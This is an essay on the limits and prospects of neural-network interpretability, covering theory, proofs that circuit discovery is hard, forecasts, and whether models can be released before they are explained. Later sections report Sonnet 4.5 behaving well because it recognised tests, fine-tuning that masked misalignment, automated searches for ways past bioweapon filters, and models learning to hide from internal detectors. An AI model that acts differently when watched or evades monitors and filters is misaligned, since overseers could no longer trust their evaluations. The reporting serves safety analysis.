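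The paper offers five lines of evidence. Researchers can calculate the whole course of training for some simplified networks. These networks learn the largest patterns in the data first, much as ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Networks become easier to analyse when researchers treat them as infinitely wide, because individual neurons stop mattering. Some overall measurements follow simple laws. Theorists have learned how to adjust the step size as a network gets wider, so a developer can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Finally, different networks often learn similar things. For example, image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

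One of the simple laws concerns how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Suppose that in one direction the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the lowest point and $\lambda$ is the curvature. The gradient is $\lambda w$, so a training step with step size $\eta$ gives

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\lambda w = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w$$

The distance shrinks only if $1 - \eta\lambda$ is between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda < 2/\eta$. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, each step overshoots the lowest point but halves the distance from it. At 25, each step multiplies the distance by 1.5, so training should diverge.

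In 2021 Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier and measured the loss's largest curvature in any direction. For every step size $\eta$ they chose, the curvature rose to about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there. Researchers call this limit the edge of stability, and later work explained why training survives at it. The loss isn't exactly quadratic, and the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the curvature again. Nobody has explained quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks. Still, it is impressive that the step size alone predicts where the curvature settles.

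Scaling laws are more useful to developers and less well understood. A network's loss falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data and the number of weights, but no theory can reliably predict the exponents. Simon and colleagues list this among ten open problems that they expect researchers to solve within a decade.

They also answer people who think that no theory will come. The most common objection is that if there were a theory, somebody would have found it after decades of trying. They reply that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are cheap and quick, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another objection is that language models are too complicated. They concede that a theory of a complete model will take considerable time, but argue that theories of the parts are already useful. They think the field needs a theory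 of data as well as one of learning. These replies show that the lack of a theory so far is weak evidence against one, but the paper's title makes a stronger claim.

### What such a theory would say about goblins

Learning mechanics is meant to predict averages. Simon and colleagues say it should not describe everything, because a fully detailed description would be as large as the thing it describes. But an odd behaviour that is obvious to users can barely change an average.

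Suppose that at one position in every hundred, a model wrongly gives the word "goblin" a probability of 1%, taken proportionally from all the other words. It would produce about one goblin per 10,000 tokens, which is enough for people to notice. At each of those positions the loss rises by $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01, so the average loss rises by 0.0001. If the average loss is about 2, this is an increase of 0.005%. A scaling law could therefore predict the model's loss very well without revealing that the model overuses the word.

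Simon and colleagues reply to people who care mainly about behaviour that networks need to be studied at several levels. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They accept that their own level, learning mechanics, is too low to settle questions of meaning by itself. This seems right, but it also means that their theory could succeed completely without explaining behaviour such as the goblins.

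There is a less direct way in which it could help. When training changes the weights only slightly, the network's output $f$ changes almost in proportion. A small step that reduces the squared error on one training example $x'$, whose correct output is $y'$, therefore changes the output on another input $x$ by about

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta\, K(x, x')\,\big(y' - f(x')\big), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')$$

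Theorists call $K$ the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the network's answers to the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, so it estimates how much training on one example affects the answer to another. An engineer looking for a training-level explanation wants to know something close to this, and researchers have built methods from the kernel that trace answers back to training data.

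The approximation should work best for fine-tuning, which some evidence suggests is nearly linear in this sense. The theorem on subliminal learning relies on the same idea. The approximation should work worse for long training runs, because networks that stay in this linear regime throughout hardly change their internal representations, while the networks people use learn new ones.

Critics of the paper reply that it makes a good case for some theory of some aspects of training, but a weaker one for a theory of deep learning. Much of the work explains patterns that experimenters had already found. Engineers could also reach its best practical result, the rule for reusing a step size, by trial and error or with a very simple model. Simon and colleagues themselves write that theory plays little role in the everyday practice of deep learning. Some critics think the missing piece is a theory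 of data, because a network's abilities have to reflect the structure of what it learned from. The goblins fit this criticism quite well, since the evidence pointed to one reward and some recycled examples, which no general law of training would have singled out.

### Proofs that circuits are hard to find

Even with a finished theory of training, someone would have to find the mechanism behind a behaviour in a particular network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case.

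In one version, a researcher wants a circuit, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. Running a proposed circuit is an easy way to check it, but finding one is much harder, because a network with only 300 neurons has $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible subsets. Adolfi and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems. Computer scientists have looked for such methods for decades without success, and most believe that none exist.

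Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow. It also remains hard if the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest one, at least under the standard kinds of approximation the researchers examined. Their proofs cover multi-layer perceptrons, which are also components of language models.

However, a worst-case proof shows only that any fast method would fail on some networks, and those may not be networks that anyone trains. Engineers regularly face another NP-complete problem, satisfiability, which involves choosing true or false for many variables so that a long list of conditions holds. Their software works reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the search for a circuit on one input into satisfiability and use the same software.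 They couldn't do this for circuits that must work on every input.

Another way round the problem is to accept a circuit that may include unnecessary neurons. Suppose a researcher removes neurons from a network in a fixed order. The behaviour is present at the start and absent once every neuron is gone, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. The researcher can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests in a network of a million neurons. The neurons left just before the break form a working circuit. At least one of them is essential, but a great many may do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular methods for finding circuits often do something like this, which would explain why the methods' results can be both interesting and unreliable.

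*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a small example of how a search can stop too early. A network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts, whose outputs it combines with "exclusive or" (written $\oplus$). The first part outputs $x_2$, the second and third output $x_1$, the fourth and fifth output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the sixth always outputs 0. Equal outputs cancel in pairs, so the network outputs $x_2$.

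Suppose a search has cut the network down to the first three parts. This circuit can still be made smaller, even though removing any one part gives wrong answers. The second and third parts cancel each other out, so if both are removed, the first part gives the right answers alone. The second and fourth parts together also give the right answers without the first. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* showed that in trained networks, too, more than one circuit can explain the same behaviour.

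Hadad and colleagues then searched for circuits in real image classifiers, using software that can prove a circuit stays close to the full network over a continuous range of inputs. Circuits found by the usual methods, which check only a sample of inputs, could fail after tiny changes to the input. The worst case therefore didn't prevent useful results on these networks, but they were small. Finding a circuit from which no single part can be removed may take a number of tests that grows with the square of the number of parts. For a million parts, that could mean a trillion tests, each requiring a proof.

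Large trained networks may have some structure that makes good circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far is against this, though they don't think their results should discourage people from trying.

The proofs also weaken the claim about engineers less than they first appear to, because few of the successful explanations needed a smallest circuit. An automated investigator renamed two variables and found out why Gemma misread a function. OpenAI compared scored answers to find the reward that favoured goblins. The proofs matter more to a developer who needs a guarantee that no other part of the network can produce a dangerous behaviour.

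### Explanations as long as the model

Every output has a cause in the network's arithmetic, but a person may not be able to grasp it. To produce one token, a model with eight billion weights performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions, which would take about 500 years to read at one per second. The useful question is therefore when there is a shorter account of this arithmetic that a person could follow.

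The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ of a function $f$ is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a function $g$ that stands in for the model $f$, and proves that if $g$ is simpler, meaning $K(g) < K(f)$, it must be wrong on at least one input. If $g$ agreed with the model on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$.

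Some functions have no short explanation. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, but fewer than $2^{901}$ programs of 900 bits or less. So at most one in $2^{99}$ sets of answers has a program even 10% shorter than the plain list. Allowing some error doesn't always help much. For functions that are merely smooth, Rao shows that the complexity of an adequate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

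Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. Suppose $e$ is an explanation from which one could calculate all the model's probabilities for a prompt $x$, and $|e|$ is its length in bits. For any answer $y$,

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + |e| + 2\log_2(|e| + 1) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c$$

The first term is small when the model gives the answer a high probability $Q$. On the right, $C$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the prompt, and the constant $c$ is the same for every model.

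If a model reliably recites a poem when given its title, someone with a completely faithful explanation of the model could calculate its probabilities and would need only a few more bits to pick out the poem. The explanation and those bits together therefore store the poem. If the poem can't be compressed below 5,000 bits, the explanation can't be much shorter than that, apart from a fixed constant. Suzuki and Wang conclude that in a complex environment, a model that performs well can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful.

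The example also shows that this rules out little. "The model memorised the poem" is a good explanation for most purposes, although nobody could recite the poem from it. Suzuki and Wang prove nothing about partial explanations, which they recommend aiming for. Rao finds that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold in a limited region of inputs. Most questions about unexpected behaviour are limited in this way.

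A more worrying possibility is that even one narrow behaviour comes from many small accidents in the training data. Suppose a model calls the hero of a story Sarah instead of Anna, and its preference is the sum of 10,000 tiny influences, each worth 0.001, of which 5,050 favour Sarah and 4,950 favour Anna. Sarah wins by 0.1. Removing any 101 of the influences in her favour would make Anna win, but those 101 can be chosen in an enormous number of ways, and there is no reason to call any one choice the cause. If the influences follow no pattern, an exact description of which changes to the data would alter the name cannot be much shorter than the full list.

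Even here, part of the behaviour has a short explanation. The two names were almost tied, so many small changes to the prompt should switch them, and an engineer can test that. The near-tie explains why the choice is unstable but not why the answer was Sarah. The unstable behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues left out of their main test may be similar, although they successfully trained a model to predict such changes, which suggests some pattern.

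The argument from small accidents is weaker for behaviour that recurs in thousands of unrelated conversations. If a model keeps bringing up goblins, a common cause is more likely than thousands of independent accidents that all push it the same way. That cause may still account for only part of the effect, and the rest may come from many minor influences that nobody will ever list.

### Steam engines and thermodynamics

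Simon and colleagues compare deep learning to the steam engine, which people built by trial and error before anyone had a theory of heat. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the founding work of thermodynamics until 1824. The theory eventually explained much more than engines. As this example shows, a technology that lacks a theory can still gain one later.

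What Carnot's work led to was a limit on efficiency, the share of the heat that an engine can turn into work:

$$\text{efficiency} \le 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

The temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With steam at 150°C (423 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K), no engine can turn more than 26% of the heat into work, however well it is built. Engineers could use this limit to understand why hotter steam was better and when further tinkering was pointless. To find out why a particular boiler had burst, they still had to examine it for corrosion, a bad seam or a jammed valve. Learning mechanics aims at something like the efficiency limit, but most of the unexpected behaviours in the record are more like burst boilers, which have to be examined individually.

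The comparison is also weaker for machines that change quickly. An inspector who found a weak seam in one boiler could warn the owners of similar boilers, which might stay in use for decades. An explanation of a language model's behaviour may come out after its developer has replaced the model. A general law avoids this problem if it also covers the replacement, as Carnot's limit applied to engines that nobody had yet invented.

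The laws of learning mechanics may be less general than Carnot's limit, which doesn't depend on an engine's design. The edge of stability at $2/\eta$, for example, is a result for plain gradient descent that uses the whole training set at every step. Developers train large language models on small batches with methods that adjust the step size for each weight, and theorists are still working out how far their results extend to this kind of training.

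## Forecasts, and whether explanation keeps pace with new models

An explanation that arrives after the developer has replaced the model may be correct but too late to help. How often this happens will depend on whether interpretability improves faster than the models do. Several people close to the field have made predictions about this, some with dates.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. He described an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would probably reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power and the flaws that let users get around its safeguards. His forecast is for 2030 to 2035, so it is too early to judge.

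Anthropic itself had a nearer goal, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei was in a hurry because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work.

As of late October 2026, Anthropic seems not to have said publicly whether it still expects to reach that goal. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a list of safety goals with deadlines, doesn't mention it. Until 19 October the roadmap included a more modest goal, which is now recorded in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). By 1 October 2026, Anthropic was to use interpretability in its checks of new models in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of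 this goal, and warned that such work on a new frontier model might not be finished before the model's release.

When Anthropic retired the goal, it reported that interpretability had become an important part of these checks. Every recent system card (the report it publishes with a new model) included interpretability evidence, but the company did not say whether that evidence had revealed anything that behavioural tests missed. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic said it was retiring the goal while it considered which goals do most for alignment, so the decision doesn't show that the interpretability work failed.

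Published tests still make the 2027 goal look unlikely. The tools that helped most in AuditBench don't read activations. Karvonen and colleagues tried three interpretability tools on behaviour nobody had planted, and none added anything. Anthropic may have better tools that it hasn't published. But even if it met the goal, it would struggle to prove it, because to show that it had detected most problems it would have to estimate how many it had missed.

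### How far the field has to go

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much less hopeful. On If Anyone Builds It, the site that accompanies their book, they guess, with no calculation behind it, that interpretability has come between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to being able to deal with AI's big problems.

Even if the guess is right, the date it implies depends heavily on how the field grows. If the field's achievements doubled every year, they would take 5.6 years to grow 50-fold and 12.3 years to grow 5,000-fold. The shorter time roughly agrees with Amodei's bet. If the field had taken ten years to get 1/50th of the way and kept adding the same amount each year, it would need another 490 years. Nobody has a good enough measure of progress to choose between these growth patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to see interpretability catching up at its current pace, because each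 new generation of models typically brings a large jump in complexity.

They also guess that in early 2025 the field had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable. Its progress might therefore be slow mainly because the field is small. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021) similarly argued that machine learning researchers had made less progress than neuroscientists partly because they had hardly tried. In 1953 researchers with crude electrodes found regions of rats' brains where a current acted as a reward, even though they couldn't copy a brain or rerun it on a different input, as researchers can with a neural network.

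The number of people trying to explain neural networks grew in five years from a handful to potentially hundreds, according to an estimate in Wiblin's September 2025 interview with Nanda for the podcast 80,000 Hours. Over the same period Nanda, one of the field's leading researchers, became less hopeful.

### Why Nanda gave up on full understanding

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that when he entered the field, it seemed plausible that people could understand everything important in a network, and his work on modular addition encouraged him. According to *Neel Nanda*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, he has been more pessimistic about this since mid-2024. He used to think interpretability had a low chance of being "an incredibly big deal", and now thinks it has a high chance of being a medium one. He no longer expects it to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because deception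 could always be present in the parts nobody understands. He doesn't expect any other method to guarantee this either.

His team at Google DeepMind set out its new approach later that year in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations. It now thinks it would have learned much faster by testing them on practical tasks. It therefore starts with a task, tries the simplest method, and turns to complicated ones only if that fails.

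The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

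The experiment was valuable because a company could have taken the 0% as a reason to release the model, but it explained little. It doesn't show how the model recognises a test or which part of training taught it to, and Nanda's team says the researchers had a highly incomplete understanding of what was happening. The team adds that such an intervention can have side effects, so some of the 8% might not be behaviour the model had been suppressing.

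Leo Gao defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares a fix that nobody understands to repairing software by switching settings until it works, with no way to know when it will break again. He also thinks the field has made progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together have over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand the result in a day. But the team did this in new models trained to have simple circuits, and still only hopes to extend the method to existing models. Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation he can devise.

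A commenter replied that nobody could keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that a perfect answer to even one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If Gao would settle for answers that are merely well supported, the commenter saw little difference between his programme and the pragmatic one. That seems right about what to expect from explanations. But researchers would work on different things under each programme, and Gao's small transparent models might produce methods that nobody would find by starting from this year's problems.

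### The case against the mechanistic programme

Other critics wanted a more complete change of direction. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott (2025) argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could explain the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes, in about a paragraph. A short summary would also leave out the rare cases where no simple rule applies, which are often the dangerous ones. They compare a model to a driver who can't say why he chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences affected the choice.

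Their essay in AI Frontiers also reviews the field's record. Besides saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, it cites a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different set of texts. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months analysing how the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla did one task. The components the team identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on all this work "roughly nonexistent" and recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, an approach Hendrycks has worked on.

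Like Suzuki and Wang's proof, the argument about compression counts only against a complete explanation of a model. The driver may have no reason for choosing his parking space, but if he hits a wall on the way out, there is probably a fairly short explanation.

Hendrycks and Hiscott judged the record too harshly, even as it stood in May 2025. Two months earlier, Yona and colleagues had traced the repeated-word failure to a particular part of the network and used the mechanism to predict new cases. But some of the most useful results since then support the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. The directions for toxic personas, and the one that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5, are patterns across many neurons, and researchers found them without tracing a circuit.

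### How a backlog grows

Suppose that every unexpected behaviour does have an explanation that people could find. They might still fall behind. Say that a developer's models show 10 new behaviours a month and its researchers explain 6 (both rates are invented). If $\lambda$ is the monthly number of new behaviours and $\mu$ the number explained, the backlog after $t$ months is

$$B(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

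If the researchers take the behaviours in order, a new one waits about $B(t)/\mu$ months. The backlog is 48 after one year and 96 after two, so the wait grows from 8 months to 16. The researchers explain every behaviour eventually, but if the developer replaces its models every six months, any behaviour found after the ninth month waits longer for an explanation than a model stays in use.

Now suppose the developer fixes all 10 behaviours every month, by retraining the model or adding a line to its prompt. Users would see nothing wrong while the list of unexplained behaviours kept growing. In 2019 the law professor Jonathan Zittrain called such a gap intellectual debt, which people take on when they adopt something that works and leave the explanation for later.

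Such debt can be harmless for a long time. Doctors recommended aspirin for some 70 years before anyone showed how it relieves pain. The debt causes problems when something changes. For example, when Anthropic's engineers removed an old workaround from their serving software, users encountered the deeper bug it had been hiding.

The example is too pessimistic in some ways. It treats every behaviour as a separate problem, whereas Land and Bartolo's account of glitch tokens covers thousands of strings in dozens of models. Researchers can also skip trivial cases. If only one new behaviour in ten matters, a team that can explain six a month has plenty of time, provided it can tell which ones matter. That isn't always obvious at first. OpenAI did not find the first goblins alarming, and GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found out where they came from.

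A developer might also stop trying to explain the unexpected behaviours of a model it has retired, but this shrinks the backlog only if the next model doesn't inherit them. No developer seems to publish the rates at which it finds and explains such behaviours, so nobody outside can tell whether the backlog is growing.

### AI systems that do some of the explaining

The rate of explanation could rise quickly, because AI systems already do part of the work. The agent that found why Gemma misread a function costs a dollar or two per case. Nanda's team counts investigations that agents can run by themselves among the field's recent successes.

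This kind of automation helps most with input-level explanations, which require only editing prompts and counting the answers. A training-level explanation may require training the model again, which takes about as much compute whether a person or an agent designed the experiment. Explanations of mechanisms are often limited by the method itself, and an agent using a tool that can't distinguish causes from surrounding detail will still produce weak explanations, though faster.

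Anthropic also planned an automated review of a representative sample of its training data and rewards, to find serious conflicts with its published principles for Claude that Claude itself could detect. The review found nothing that existing checks weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. The data may have been clean. But a search for serious violations would probably ignore an answer that mentions a goblin, and the goblins became a problem only because there were so many such answers.

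AI also speeds up the discovery of failures. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated system that looks for ways around the classifiers, or filters, that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Tested on 8 questions and 3 generations of classifier, the system beat the best human entry from the company's bug bounties in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties took weeks to months. Finding ways past a filter is useful, but it doesn't explain why the filter missed them.

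Suppose AI doubles both rates in the invented example, so that the developer finds 20 behaviours a month and explains 12. The backlog then grows twice as fast, and the wait after a year is still 8 months. The developer is still better off, because it has found and explained more behaviours that would have existed anyway.

Anthropic thinks that as soon as early 2027 its systems could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams in several fields, including AI. Such systems could explain much more than people do now, but they would also help build new models that need explaining. Which effect is larger depends partly on how companies divide the systems' time between the two tasks. So far, companies have put far more people and money into building models than into understanding them.

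### Releasing a model before anyone can explain it

Many people think a developer can release a model responsibly without explaining everything odd about it, as long as it fixes the problems it finds and watches for new ones. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its assessments and monitoring were enough to support the claim that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models was very low, though not negligible. Nanda favours combining imperfect safeguards. Probes, for example, need so little computation that they can run on every conversation, although he notes that people haven't yet had much chance to try to defeat them. Hendrycks and Hiscott also think that safety can improve a great deal without anyone understanding the mechanisms inside models.

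Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to expose its weaknesses. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to stop working as the stakes rise and people try harder to defeat them.

The comparison with medicine supports this view less than it seems to, because models keep changing. Patients benefited from aspirin long before anyone could explain how it worked, and since the molecule is still the same, a trial from decades ago still applies. A developer that changes its model every few months has to repeat its tests, and a fix that worked on the last model may not work on the next.

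People who think fixes and monitoring are not enough can point to test results that were good for the wrong reason. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% because it recognised the tests. Harmless fine-tuning has hidden emergent misalignment from general tests without removing it. Without some idea of the cause, a developer can't know which further prompts to try.

Using a detector to make repairs is also dangerous. A commenter on Gao's essay warned that training against a signal from inside the model rewards the model for hiding whatever the signal detects. For this reason, Amodei recommends treating interpretability like a hidden exam. He says developers should be very hesitant to train on its results and shouldn't consult it too often during one training run, since each look leaks a little information about the exam into training. Following this advice would rule out some of the quickest fixes.

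The pressure to find fixes can also affect what researchers study. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when a field measures both understanding and successful intervention, the second measure displaces the first. The 9.11 error shows how this might happen. Suppressing a few neurons corrected the answer, which was enough for anyone measuring only corrected answers, and few people then had a reason to ask whether larger models made the mistake in the same way.

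The more harm an unexpected behaviour could do, the more fully a developer should explain it before releasing the model. If a model mentions goblins too often, the developer can release it with a filter and study the cause later. If an agent has attacked another company's servers, a fix that worked in the known case is much weaker grounds for release, because nobody knows what other circumstances would trigger the same behaviour.

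Explanations can arrive before a model's release, as when Anthropic's researchers traced Opus 4.6's Russian answers to mismatched training data. But under the goal that Anthropic retired in October, the company had to complete its audit only before publicly releasing a significantly more capable model. It could usually start using the model internally while the audit was under way, and it thought the interpretability work in particular might not be ready in time.

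If the work isn't ready, the company must either wait or decide on the behavioural evidence alone. In 2025 Amodei doubted that companies would accept any slowdown, given the money at stake. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, and that they could use some of that time for interpretability. Anthropic has since promised to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for how governments could directly influence the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to propose one.
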